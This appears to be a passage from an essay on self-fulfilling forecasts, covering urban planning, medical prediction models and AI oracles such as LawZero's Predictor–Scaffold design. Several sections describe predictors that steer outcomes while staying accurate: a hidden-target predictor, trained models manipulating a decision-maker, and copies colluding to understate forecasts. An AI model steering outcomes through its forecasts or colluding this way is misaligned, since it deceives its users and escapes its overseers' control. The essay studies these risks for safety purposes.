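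The proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities, but rival planning bodies seldom have even the same information. The proof also assumes that each predictor will take points from the others whenever it can. Two predictors that coordinated could both understate their forecasts for the northern road and score zero, the same score they would get by being honest. Copies of one model share more information than rival planners do, but they may also find it easier to coordinate.

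Predictors still have only a weak incentive to be honest about the road the council rejects. A predictor gains nothing by misstating its forecast for that road, and an extreme misstatement is risky because a rival might get the road built and profit from the error. The council can strengthen the incentive by sometimes choosing at random. Unlike in Chen and colleagues' scheme, it can limit the random choice to options it would be willing to take if it knew the truth. Hudson also describes a rule that rewards honesty about every option, under which the council picks any option on which the predictors disagree. But even a tiny forecasting error would then make the council pick an option for no good reason.

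Hudson tested joint scoring on simulated decisions with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. The training deliberately let models adjust their forecasts to influence the choice. Models trained alone became the most accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, because they pushed it towards predictable ones. But their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first, then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. When models were trained with zero-sum joint scoring, accuracy across all eight actions and the quality of the decisions both kept rising.

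In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Training that compared two different forecasts from the same model reduced the manipulation faster and further than training that only removed the incentive. Hudson suspected this was because the decision-maker tried a wider range of actions. A model trained against an exact copy of its own forecasts improved no faster than one with the incentive removed. These were small models in an artificial world where the manipulation was built into the training, so the results don't show how language models advising real councils would behave.

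### Checking a no-build forecast

Highway agencies that publish build and no-build forecasts also see only one of them tested. Illinois built the Interstate 355 extension, so nobody can count the residents Will County would have had without it. Illinois shelved the Illiana Expressway, so the census can test the consultants' no-build forecast for 2040, but any forecast of the expressway's effect will remain untested. Even the no-build test is imperfect, because the judge found that the no-build figure might already have included the road.

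Cancelled roads therefore offer some check on no-build forecasts, as in the comparison of Danish and English road projects. But governments don't cancel roads at random. If they tend to cancel roads where traffic has been lower than they expected, the no-build forecasts for those roads will look less accurate than the ones for roads that went ahead.

A government with twenty proposed bypasses it considers equally worthwhile, and money for only ten, could draw lots to decide which to build. This would fairly test both the build and the no-build forecasts without building any road the government thought was a mistake, provided the towns were far enough apart that a bypass at one didn't draw growth away from another.

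## Who should choose among several self-fulfilling answers?

Conditional forecasts suit a council making one decision about one road. They help less when a forecast affects the outcome through many people's choices. Heitzig gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and it will affect how much they invest and how hard everyone works. Answers of 10%, 80% and 90% would each prove accurate, but 80% is unstable because a slightly lower figure would discourage people enough to push the real chance below that figure. The founder wants to know what will happen once everybody has read the answer, and accuracy alone can't determine which of the three the oracle should give.

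If a predictor's training ignores the effects of its answers, arbitrary details such as its starting point decide which self-consistent answer it gives. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson prefer such a predictor to one that optimises the choice, and think it could be safe if a randomly picked self-consistent answer is likely to be safe. The newspaper's bank forecast doesn't meet that condition, because two of its three self-consistent answers make a run more likely than not.

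Two detailed proposals would take the choice away from the predictor. One would give it to separate code that people can inspect, and the other to a mathematical rule that designers fix before anyone asks a question.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. The paper noted that even a purely predictive system might get to "freely choose" among self-fulfilling prophecies. It proposed training the system on a fixed dataset with no feedback from the world, giving it no memory between questions, and letting users ask counterfactual questions. But a founder can't use a counterfactual question to learn what will happen after her investors read the answer.

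LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) introduced a design that directly answers her question and presented it as a formal safety case. Yoshua Bengio led the team at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit. The design separates a Predictor, which estimates probabilities, from a Scaffold, the code that selects which estimates to release.

The Predictor learns by approximating Bayes' rule. It starts with a broad range of possible causal explanations of the world, favouring short ones, and gives more weight to those that better explain a fixed dataset. Developers may penalise it for departing from the probabilities this calculation implies. They must not reward or penalise it for what happens after people read its answers, or use such results to choose between saved versions of it. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training.

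They also want developers to label the data by source. If a planning office publishes a claim that the town will have 80,000 households, the dataset records who published the claim and when. The Predictor separately estimates the probability that the claim is true. This is meant to let the Predictor explain what planners write without adopting their motives.

The Predictor treats its own published answer as an intervention, meaning a value set from outside. For the road-building town, the Scaffold could query the Predictor for how many households would come if the published forecast were 40,000, then 50,000, and so on. The results would form a table of the town's reaction function, with one row for each published forecast. Given the data and the starting assumptions, each row has one correct entry. A choice among answers arises only when the Scaffold looks for a forecast that matches its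 own predicted outcome and finds both 40,000 and 80,000.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate what they want to prevent with an object that moves one step left or right each turn. If the published forecast gives a step to the right a chance between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual chance, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor with a secret target ten steps to the right could publish 75% whenever the object was left of the target and 25% whenever it was right of it. This would steer the object to the target while keeping every forecast accurate.

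Their formal version of consequence-invariance uses symmetry to rule out a predictor that pulls the object towards ten on the right from every side. Left and right are interchangeable in this world, so if the predictor publishes 75% for a step to the right from one position, it must publish 75% for a step to the left from the mirror-image position. It could still pull the object towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

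The symmetry requirement protects against a predictor's leaning only to the extent that the possible outcomes are symmetric. A town with a new sewer and a large loan is not a mirror image of a town with neither, so the requirement probably does little to stop a predictor from leaning towards one of them. In such cases, the design relies on the Scaffold and on training that doesn't reward leaning.

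### Selection by audited code

Bengio and colleagues require the Scaffold to choose among self-consistent answers by explicit criteria that people can audit. Acceptable criteria include how well the Predictor's probabilities fit past data, how closely a forecast matches the outcome it would bring about, and how likely that outcome is to involve a specified harm.

In the road-building town, the first two of these don't help, because the fit to past data is the same whichever forecast the Scaffold publishes, and both 40,000 and 80,000 match their outcomes exactly. That leaves harm, so the choice depends on which harm the designers wrote down. The Scaffold will publish 40,000 if they wrote down a council that can't repay its sewer loan, and 80,000 if they wrote down families who can't find homes.

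Choosing this way is steering, because the Scaffold picks a forecast for the outcome that the forecast will bring about. This is much like the French planners' "indicative" forecasts. The advantage over a predictor with a hidden preference is that anyone with access to the code can find the Scaffold's preference. But an audit can show only that the Scaffold followed its rule, and the townspeople might have chosen a different rule.

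The growth-cap town has no self-consistent forecast. Bengio and colleagues suggest that in such cases the Scaffold could publish the forecast with the smallest gap between the number and the outcome predicted if that number is published. For this town, it would publish 60,000 while the Predictor's output was 40,000. Unless the Scaffold also published the gap, readers would think the system predicted 60,000.

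The Scaffold can also withhold an answer. It first uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of the specified harm, compared with saying nothing. (The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that the harm happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) If the increase reaches a threshold, the Scaffold withholds the answer. This guardrail counts only the harm that an answer would add. Suppose the council builds nothing without a forecast, and families then go without homes. The guardrail would never count that as a reason to publish. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that situations where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

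### What the safety bound covers

Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. They call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, even after the guardrail has filtered them, would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a limit that the designers choose. The result is

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If we group all the Predictors that training might start from by how far they are from the honest probabilities, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the most that training could multiply the dangerous share in any group. If at most one in a billion Predictors in each group were dangerous, and training made dangerous ones at most a thousand times as common, the chance of ending up with one would be at most one in a million.

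The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on whether R and C are actually small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm would require it to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

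Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, the share could be vastly larger. A Predictor that had learned to underrate slow, cumulative harm might make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. They accept that harmful errors could be much less rare than they estimate if those errors lie in directions in which Predictors commonly vary.

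The argument about C is that training doesn't reward causing harm, so it shouldn't favour the dangerous cases except by accident. Neither C nor R can be calculated in practice. If testers found many dangerous Predictors at one distance from the honest probabilities, that would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

The safety case also depends on two more assumptions. The first is that nobody designed the dataset or the starting assumptions to produce a particular outcome, and the second is that an ideally honest Predictor would be safe behind the guardrail over its whole period of use. The second needs its own evidence because the guardrail checks one answer at a time. An answer that increased the log-odds of a disaster by 0.5 would raise a 1% chance to only 1.6%, but ten such answers would raise it to 60% if their effects added up.

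Bengio and colleagues leave out mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, harmful uses of accurate answers, and questions an attacker designs to fool the system. They also leave out goal-seeking systems that use the Predictor as a component, and several Predictors that influence one another, as neighbouring councils' separate oracles would. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats the Predictor as one part of a larger system with independent verification and operational controls.

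The bound also has little bearing on the choice between 40,000 and 80,000. It limits the danger from a Predictor that makes coordinated mistakes, but the system can publish either number without any mistake. If one of the two futures is harmful, only the guardrail or the selection rule can keep the system from bringing it about.

### When old forecasts enter the training data

The ban on feedback applies within a single training run. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to observe what happened after the system published its answers and add this to the dataset for the next run. Chicago's planners do something similar when they fit each model to growth that earlier forecasts may have helped produce.

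Suppose the Scaffold publishes a forecast of 80,000 households, the council builds the road, and the census counts 80,000. The next Predictor learns from data that includes this town. Part of what it learns is true, because the road now exists and a forecast of 40,000 households for a town with an expressway and a trunk sewer would be wrong.

It is harder to learn what the first forecast did. Perhaps the town was booming and would have reached 80,000 anyway, or perhaps the forecast got the road built and the road brought the households. Both explanations imply exactly what the census found, so the census result isn't evidence for one over the other. If the Predictor began by giving them equal odds, it would still give them equal odds after this town and after ten more with the same forecast and result.

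The loop is like the planners' in that the record never shows what a different forecast would have led to. But the planners' method also creates false confidence, because it counts growth along a road as evidence for more growth there, whatever caused the road. A Predictor whose data include the earlier forecast, with its date and source, can at least consider that forecast as a possible cause of what followed and remain unsure. This holds only if the developers record the forecasts and the Predictor's calculation is close enough to Bayes' rule to keep giving weight to both explanations.

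A town whose council received a high forecast but ran out of money for the road would help distinguish the two explanations. Bengio and colleagues also suggest creating small artificial situations in which a prediction affects its own outcome, and adding the results to the data. These could teach the Predictor that forecasts have effects, though not how strongly a particular council responds to them.

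Retraining of this kind looks like influence rather than steering. The earlier forecast changes the next Predictor's training data, but that Predictor gains nothing from the change, because training rewards it for explaining whatever data it gets. Raising the council's threshold to 90,000 would distinguish influence from steering, as it did for the two planners. If the Predictor had information about the change, the Scaffold would drop 80,000 from its list, whereas a system that aimed to get the road built would raise its forecast to 90,000.

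Steering could return when people choose which design to keep. If a company tried several Scientist AIs in different towns and developed the one with the best record, it would favour starting assumptions that lead to predictable towns, just like the company that copied its best-scoring models.

Bengio and colleagues say that deployment outcomes must not shape the selection of future Predictors, which would rule out choosing a design because its deployed forecasts came true. But their formal requirement covers only the training objective, the updates and the choice between saved versions, all within one training run. People decide which design to fund outside that run, often after customers have noticed whose forecasts came true. Developers could keep to the principle by comparing designs only on questions that were already settled when the forecasts were made.

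### A set of answers fixed by a rule

Heitzig would remove the choice by having the oracle report a set of values instead of one. Designers would fix in advance the rule that determines the set, so neither the oracle nor any code around it would choose among the answers.

The rule has to allow for what readers do with a set. An investor who reads "10%, 80% or 90%" may decide to believe 90% and act on that. Write C for the reported set and f(C) for what would happen if the oracle reported it. Heitzig calls C strongly self-consistent if

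C = { f(C′) for every C′ that is part of C }

where the parts include the whole of C and also the empty set, which stands for no answer. However readers narrow the set down, the outcome is still in the set, and the set contains no value that some such reading wouldn't bring about. Because the empty set counts as a part, C always includes what would happen without an answer.

A simpler rule would require only that the outcome of reporting C be somewhere in C. Under that rule, "10%" alone and "90%" alone would both pass, and somebody would have to choose between them. "Anything from 0% to 100%" would also always pass, but the founder would learn nothing from it.

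Several sets can be strongly self-consistent, but the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that one of them lies inside all the others. Heitzig calls it the least fixed point and proposes it as the oracle's answer. The procedure for finding it starts with the outcome if the oracle says nothing, then adds the outcome if the oracle reported that value. Next it adds the outcome of reporting each combination of the values collected so far, and it repeats this step until no new values appear. If the values approach a limit without reaching it, the set also includes the limit. The amount of computation grows quickly, since 20 values have more than a million combinations.

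In Heitzig's startup example, the chance of success without an answer is 40%. Announcing 40% would discourage people and lower the chance to about 31%. Announcing 31% would lower it to about 23%, and further rounds would lower it towards 10%. Heitzig also assumes that a wide range of values unsettles the founder and pulls the outcome back towards 40%. The least set then contains everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered values up to 40%. It leaves out both 80% and 90%, because a process that starts at 40% never gets past 80%, the point above which confidence reinforces itself.

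Heitzig's intervals are easier to read. One end is the outcome without an answer, and the other is the self-consistent forecast that the founder would reach by repeatedly asking again. Her interval would therefore be 10% to 40%. If her chance without an answer had been 85%, the interval would have been 85% to 90%. These intervals require that a higher forecast never lowers her chance, that her chance changes without jumps as the forecast changes, and that giving her a range never leads to a chance outside the range of chances that the single values in it would produce.

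Heitzig's even-handed variant starts with the no-answer outcome and every single forecast that would come true, then adds values in the same way. For the startup, it gives the whole range from 10% to 90%. Heitzig calls the choice between the two rules "a real modelling decision", so some discretion remains, but it now belongs to the designers, who use it before they know which questions people will ask.

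### The future that goes unmentioned

Suppose the road-building council builds nothing if it gets no forecast. The no-answer outcome is then 40,000 households, and a forecast of 40,000 leads to the same outcome, so the least set contains only 40,000. The even-handed variant adds 80,000 because a forecast of 80,000 would also come true. It adds no third number because the council either builds the road or doesn't, so the outcome will be one of these two however the council interprets the pair.

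| Town | Households with no forecast | Least set | Even-handed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds the road only if a forecast is high | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 and 80,000 |
| Builds the road unless a forecast is low | 80,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 and 80,000 |
| Caps growth if a forecast is high | 80,000 | 40,000 and 80,000 | 40,000 and 80,000 |

In the two road-building towns, the least set is the same as the answer to the counterfactual question that Heitzig rejects. The rule isn't biased towards small or large towns, and nobody can manipulate it to get a road built. But it consistently favours whatever would have happened without a forecast. A council that reads "40,000" learns nothing about the larger town it could have had, even though that future is just as self-consistent.

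Heitzig defends leaving such futures out by arguing that somebody who starts from the no-answer outcome and keeps asking will never reach them. This fairly describes investors who adjust their expectations a little with each new forecast, but it is much less convincing for a council, which can vote to build a road the day it learns that the road would double the town's size.

The omission could also become permanent. The oracle needs to estimate what would happen under every report it might make, but, as Heitzig notes, only the report it makes gets tested. If it reports 40,000 in town after town, its later training data will include many towns that stayed at 40,000 but none that received a forecast of 80,000. It would then have only theory from which to estimate the effect of a higher forecast.

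The even-handed set avoids this by including both futures, but it doesn't show how to reach either. The growth-cap town gets the same pair of numbers as the road-building towns, yet a council that settles on 80,000 will get 80,000 in a road-building town and 40,000 in the growth-cap town. Strong self-consistency guarantees only that the outcome will be one of the numbers in the set, which may not be the one the reader chose to believe. A council would learn more from two conditional forecasts, which attach each number to a decision.

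Heitzig suggests the least fixed point as a possible selection rule for the Scaffold of Bengio and colleagues, but notes that the rule produces a set, while their Scaffold publishes one answer. Publishing a set also leaves the choice to readers, which works best when they can decide together. The council can debate 40,000 and 80,000 and vote. The bank's depositors have no such meeting, so if they read that the chance of a run could be 10%, 60% or 90%, each has to guess which figure the others will believe.

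## When should a predictor be judged by its effects?

In the newspaper example, a forecast of either a 10% or a 90% chance of a bank run would prove accurate, but most depositors would strongly prefer the first. An editor who checked only accuracy would have no reason to prefer either. People have proposed judging forecasters by their accuracy, by the decisions their forecasts improve, by their power over outcomes, and by how they choose their answers. Anyone who used just one of these standards would approve of some forecaster that hardly anybody would want.

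### Four standards

Accuracy has the advantage that people can agree on it even when they want different outcomes. A resident who wanted a small town and a builder who wanted a large one can both compare the forecast with the census. Keyfitz warned readers of official projections that someone who picks the one with the most agreeable numbers might as well choose among random numbers.

Accurate forecasts are of little use if nobody acts on them. Keyfitz gives the examples of falling school attendance and rising numbers of pensioners, which forecasters predicted correctly and governments disregarded. Many planning scholars therefore judge a forecast by its effect on decisions. Hsing cites Isserman and Fisher's 1984 argument that a forecast can be a call for action, for example by showing a town that its young people will keep leaving unless it creates jobs.

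Romaniuc, in *Reflection on population forecasting*, goes further, describing a projection as an instrument for "creating" the future rather than "discovering" it. He would judge its usefulness by how much it contributes to decisions that shape the future, though he still wants credible analysis behind it. Wachs (2001), in *Forecasting versus envisioning*, argues that forecasting alone can't give a good enough idea of the future to guide planning, and that powerful interests use projections to justify imposing their projects on everyone else. He would keep the forecasting methods but use them to explore several futures and the policies each would need. In Hsing's version of this approach, residents and firms discuss the assumptions behind several forecasts and agree on goals. They then compare those goals with what is likely to happen if the town does nothing, to see how much they have to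 do.

De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, apply the same standard to models that governments use. They argue that people should judge a model by its effects in the world rather than by its formal properties. Some police departments, for example, score officers on their risk of a serious incident so that supervisors can step in early and prevent one.

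A third standard is the forecaster's power. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes measuring how much a firm could change people's behaviour through its predictions, whether or not it has tried to. It suggests competition regulators could use the measure to decide which firms to investigate, so a forecaster could still deserve attention even with a perfect record and no complaints against it.

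The last standard concerns how the forecaster chose the answer. The Scientist AI proposal applies it by forbidding training a predictor on what happens after people read its answers. Keyfitz similarly asked official statisticians for assurance that their errors were innocent.

### An accurate model that harms patients

The clearest case against relying on accuracy comes from medicine. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) write in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that hospitals generally adopt a prediction model because it proved accurate in validation studies. Their main example is a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to give it only to the patients likely to live longest.

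The hospital's researchers fit a model to past records and find that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. The hospital therefore stops giving those patients radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital now gives it only to patients who don't benefit from it.

In an invented example, there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and doctors give radiotherapy only to patients whose forecast chance of surviving six months is above 50%.

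| Patients | Forecast chance of surviving six months | Survivors if doctors treat everyone | Survivors if doctors follow the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| 100 with fast-growing tumours | 40% | 40 | 20 |

The rule costs 20 lives within six months. Yet the model now looks better on the most common measure of its performance, the AUC, which shows how well a model ranks patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. With two groups it comes to

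AUC = ½ × (share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours + share of deaths among patients with fast-growing tumours)

Before the rule, this is ½ × (60/100 + 60/100) = 0.60. Afterwards, it is ½ × (60/80 + 80/120) = 0.71. The ranking looks better because the patients whom the model ranked lower now die more often. The forecast of 40% is now 20 points too high, yet the average Brier loss also falls, from 0.24 to 0.22, because withholding treatment has made those patients' deaths more certain and the loss tends to be lower when outcomes are more certain.

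Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before. They assume that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and that the model divides patients into two groups. If doctors then treat only the group with the better forecast, and the treatment hurts neither group, the model is always self-fulfilling. It is also harmful if doctors used to treat everyone and the treatment helped the group they now leave out. In simulations in the paper's 2023 preprint, such harmful models appeared with treatment effects of ordinary size, and the AUC of some rose by more than 0.1.

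A calibration check would at first show that something had changed, because only 20% of patients survive in a group with a forecast of 40%. Under the same assumptions, van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model which is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has changed no outcomes. We should therefore expect any model that changes outcomes, for better or worse, to lose calibration. The usual remedy is to refit the model to recent patients. The refitted model would forecast 60% and 20% and pass every test of calibration, but doctors using it would still withhold radiotherapy from the same patients.

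Judging by accuracy can also lead a hospital to abandon a good model. Suppose a model classes 100 people as being at low risk of a heart attack and 100 as being at high risk. Without treatment, 10 people in the low-risk group and 30 in the high-risk group would have one. If doctors give the high-risk group a drug that cuts its heart attacks to 10, they prevent 20 heart attacks, but the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.50, which is no better than chance.

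Van Amsterdam and colleagues show how to tell these cases apart in their simple setting. Their method requires knowing whether the AUC rose or fell, whether doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and whether the predicted event is good or bad. A rise in the cancer model's AUC is a bad sign because the hospital used to treat everyone. The method doesn't cover doctors who already treated some patients and not others, as most doctors do.

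A rule can also keep doing harm after the facts that seemed to justify it have changed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a hospital that refuses ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted chance of survival below 10%. If the machines improve, some of those patients might do well on them, but the hospital won't find out because it never treats them that way. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that doctors lose the chance to learn even when a prediction leaves the outcome unchanged. When a patient dies because doctors withdrew treatment, the record doesn't show whether the patient would have died anyway.

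### Why good results are not enough

The cancer model would also pass a test of how its answers were chosen, because the researchers fitted it honestly to old records and nobody wanted the patients to die. The problem appears only in the model's effects, which might suggest that the hospital should judge predictors by their effects alone.

Judging a predictor by its effects requires deciding which effects count. The hospital restricted radiotherapy to spare patients its side effects, and some patients may prefer a shorter life without them. De Unánue and Sobrino accept that choosing the desired effects is a political matter, and they assign that choice to the people with a stake in the outcome instead of the technicians.

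Hsing's account of post-war French planning suggests that it matters who makes such choices. Officials and the managers of large companies planned a few basic industries together, and this worked rather well because those companies ran the industries. A second plan set targets for the whole economy. Farmers, trade unions and small businesses had no real part in making it, so they ignored it and kept lobbying for what they wanted. The economy developed quite differently from the plan.

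Measuring a forecast's effect also requires choosing an outcome to compare with the actual one. In the town from the example, the number of households, in thousands, is 20 + 0.6 × forecast, or 38 if the planners publish nothing. If they publish 50, the town gets 50,000 households, which is 12,000 more than if they had published nothing. But if they would otherwise have repeated the previous plan's forecast of 60, the town would have reached 56,000, so publishing 50 reduced the number by 6,000.

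De Unánue and Sobrino would compare a model with the organisation's current practice, because nobody can observe the world without the model once it is in use. They cite a system for reducing pretrial detention, which its developers compared with the rule that court services already followed. This is practical, but adopting a model changes the baseline. Once the hospital has adopted the cancer model, its current practice is to leave fast-growing tumours untreated, so a replacement that continued to exclude those patients would appear to do no harm.

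Rewarding a predictor for good effects also gives it an incentive to misreport. If the hospital rewarded its model for every survivor, the model would score best by forecasting 51% for the patients with fast-growing tumours. Doctors would treat them and 20 more would live. That result is hard to object to in this case, but the false forecast would have overridden the hospital's policy without the hospital's knowledge. Doctors who used the same forecast to tell patients how long they might live would be 11 points too optimistic. If they found out, they would have good reason to distrust the model's other forecasts too.

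Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, report a related argument by Khosrowi. On what he calls the appraisal view, the influence of predictions can be good, and modellers may welcome it. Khosrowi objects that values could then shape models in ways that make them less credible. He also objects to the mitigation view, on which modellers should counteract the influence, because doing so may lose its benefits.

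The hospital could get most of the benefit honestly by asking for two forecasts for each patient, one with radiotherapy and one without. Doctors would see 60% and 60% for slow-growing tumours and 40% and 20% for fast-growing ones, and could weigh the difference against the side effects. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend such models. But a hospital that has always treated everyone has no records of untreated patients, so it would need outside evidence for the second forecast.

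### Judging the use without training on the results

A hospital can measure a model's effects without rewarding the model for them. In their 2023 preprint, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, which gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compares how their patients fare with the patients of caregivers who don't have it. With the invented numbers, 50% of patients would survive under the caregivers without the model and 40% under those with it. Comparing patients before and after the hospital adopts the model is less reliable, because other treatments and policies may also have changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that American and European medicines regulators nevertheless planned to monitor mainly how well models predict.

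After such a trial, the hospital would drop its rule about radiotherapy. It would not adjust the model's parameters to raise survival, so the model would have no added incentive to skew its forecasts. The model would still learn only from cases that its forecasts could not affect. Doctors can use its accuracy on those cases to judge how far to believe it, and the trial to judge whether acting on its forecasts in a certain way does any good.

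This separation is harder to maintain in an institution that keeps or drops predictors according to results. A health service might buy models from many suppliers, drop the half whose patients do worst each year, and replace them with copies of the rest. Even if no supplier trains a model on patients' survival after release, models that get more people treated by overstating their chances will tend to multiply, as the low forecasts did when a company copied its best-scoring models.

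How fast this can happen depends on the number of rounds. If an institution keeps a fraction s of its models each round, the share with any given tendency can grow by a factor of at most 1/s, so keeping the better half can at most double it. A tendency found in one model in a million would be in no more than two in a million after one round. After 20 rounds of selection and copying, it could be in nearly all of them, because doubling 20 times multiplies the share by a little over a million. The real spread would be slower, since luck and differences between patients would also affect which models survived.

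A hospital that drops one harmful model is doing something very different from a health service that picks the models with the best patient outcomes every year and bases new ones on them. Such repeated selection amounts to training on effects, only more slowly. But this distinction assumes that nobody plans ahead. A supplier who knows that survival figures will decide next year's contract can tune the model for survival now, so a single round of selection is enough. Similarly, a planning consultant who notices that councils rehire the firms whose forecasts got roads built can tune forecasts to get roads built.

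A responsible institution has to consider results, because it couldn't keep a model that was killing patients. It can limit the pressure by rejecting models that do harm and choosing among the rest by their accuracy on settled cases. A supplier would then gain nothing by improving results beyond the minimum needed to avoid rejection, though one whose model was close to that limit would still be tempted to improve them. The institution could also change how doctors use a model before considering whether to replace it. The cancer model's forecasts were correct for patients who received radiotherapy, and the mistake was using them to decide who should receive it.

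### Measuring a predictor's power

How much any of this matters depends on how far the predictor can move the outcome. Hardt and colleagues define a firm's performative power over a population as

P = the largest value, over every predictor f the firm could release, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

Here z(u) describes what person u does now, and z_f(u) describes what that person would do if the firm released f. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a company that publishes traffic predictions. Its power is the extent to which it could change traffic by changing what it publishes. The definition can describe what a firm might do in future or measure the effect of something it has already done.

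The town that has settled at 50,000 households is the only "person" in the calculation. If its planners could publish any forecast from 0 to 100,000, they could bring about any total from 20,000 to 80,000, so their power is 30,000 households. If professional convention keeps each forecast within 10,000 of the last one, their power falls to 6,000. Anyone using the measure therefore has to decide which forecasts the planners could plausibly publish.

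Hardt and colleagues proved that a firm with little power over outcomes gains little by steering them. Compared with the best model fitted to past data, a model chosen for its effect on the data can reduce the average loss by at most 4LP, where L is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the data and P is the firm's power to change the data. For yes-or-no questions under the Brier score, L is 1. If a school district's predictions could change whether a pupil graduates for at most 1% of pupils, steering could reduce its average loss by at most 0.04. At 10% the limit would be 0.4, which guarantees nothing, since a forecaster can get a loss of 0.25 by always answering 50%.

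Competition can reduce this power. In a simple model where two firms offer identical services and users choose the better deal, neither firm has any power once the market settles. If the firms collude, they regain the power of a monopoly. Ten apps that all pass on one AI model's answers would have that power without colluding, because they are in effect a single predictor.

Outside investigators can sometimes measure a firm's power. Hardt and colleagues use an existing study of search advertising, which found that moving an advertisement from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks per view, an increase of about 21% over the second position's average. The search company can therefore noticeably change what people click on. The method assumes that what one person sees doesn't affect what another person does, which is reasonable for advertisements but not for bank runs or growing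 towns, where people react to each other as well as to the forecast.

Power also differs from harm, as Hardt and colleagues stress. Because P is an average, it can make a serious harm look negligible. If only 1% of the hospital's patients had fast-growing tumours, withholding their radiotherapy would change the outcome for just 2 patients in every 1,000, but it would halve each affected patient's chance of surviving six months. Investigators can avoid this problem by measuring the power over that group separately, but only if they think to single it out.

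### Which facts should change the verdict?

Fybish and Susnjak propose sorting predictive models by how strongly they influence outcomes and how serious the consequences are, then choosing how much human or technical intervention each needs. The planning cases suggest further questions, which the table applies to a weather forecast, a regional growth forecast, and a widely consulted AI asked about a bank.

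| | Will it rain tomorrow? | How many households will live here in 2050? | Will there be a run on this bank? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the outcome react to the forecast? | No | Probably little for the whole region, possibly a lot for one suburb | Strongly, if many depositors consult the AI |
| How many answers would come true? | One | Sometimes several | Three, in the earlier example |
| Do users have other sources? | Yes | Some, though many municipalities rely on the regional figures | Few, if rival services use the same model |
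| Can people undo what they do in response? | Usually | They can change the zoning of empty land, but not easily remove a sewer | Hardly, once the bank has closed |
| Who has authority over the goal? | Each reader | Elected councils, regional bodies and the state | Depositors and bank regulators, but not the AI company |

Accuracy is enough to judge a rain forecast, because the forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. A forecaster who exaggerated the chance of rain to make people carry umbrellas would soon have a poor record. But if the same office forecast how many people a flood would trap, a good warning would make that forecast wrong by getting people to leave. One could still judge the office's forecast of the water level by accuracy, and ask separately whether the warning reached people in time.

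The census is a fair test of a growth forecast's regional total, since new roads seem to bring few extra people to a metropolitan area as a whole. But for a single suburb, a match with the census is weak evidence of the forecasters' skill. It matters more whether they considered other forecasts for the suburb and showed them to the council.

If the forecasters showed the council that the town could end up either small or large, the council should be held responsible for choosing between them. But forecasters who published only the larger figure share the responsibility, even if it proves accurate and even if they called it a projection. Keyfitz thought official forecasts had the advantage of being open to everyone, because firms can alter them and build them into their own models. A council with the staff to do the same is less dependent on a single number.

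Effects matter most in the bank case, but rewarding a predictor for them would also be most dangerous there. Answers of 10% and 90% would both come true, so accuracy gives no basis for choosing between them. A company that trained its AI to prefer the answer with the better consequences would be deciding which banks survive, and depositors who suspected this would have no reason to believe a reassuring answer about a sound bank. The public therefore has to know how the AI arrives at its answers, and somebody with authority over banking has to decide what it should do when several answers would come true.

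This verdict applies only to the question about the bank. Accuracy is still enough when someone asks the same system whether it will rain. The company also can't reach the right verdict by examining replies one at a time. Each depositor asks in private, and a single reply leads at most one person to move their savings. But if a million customers of the same bank ask the same model, they may all read the same number on the same afternoon.
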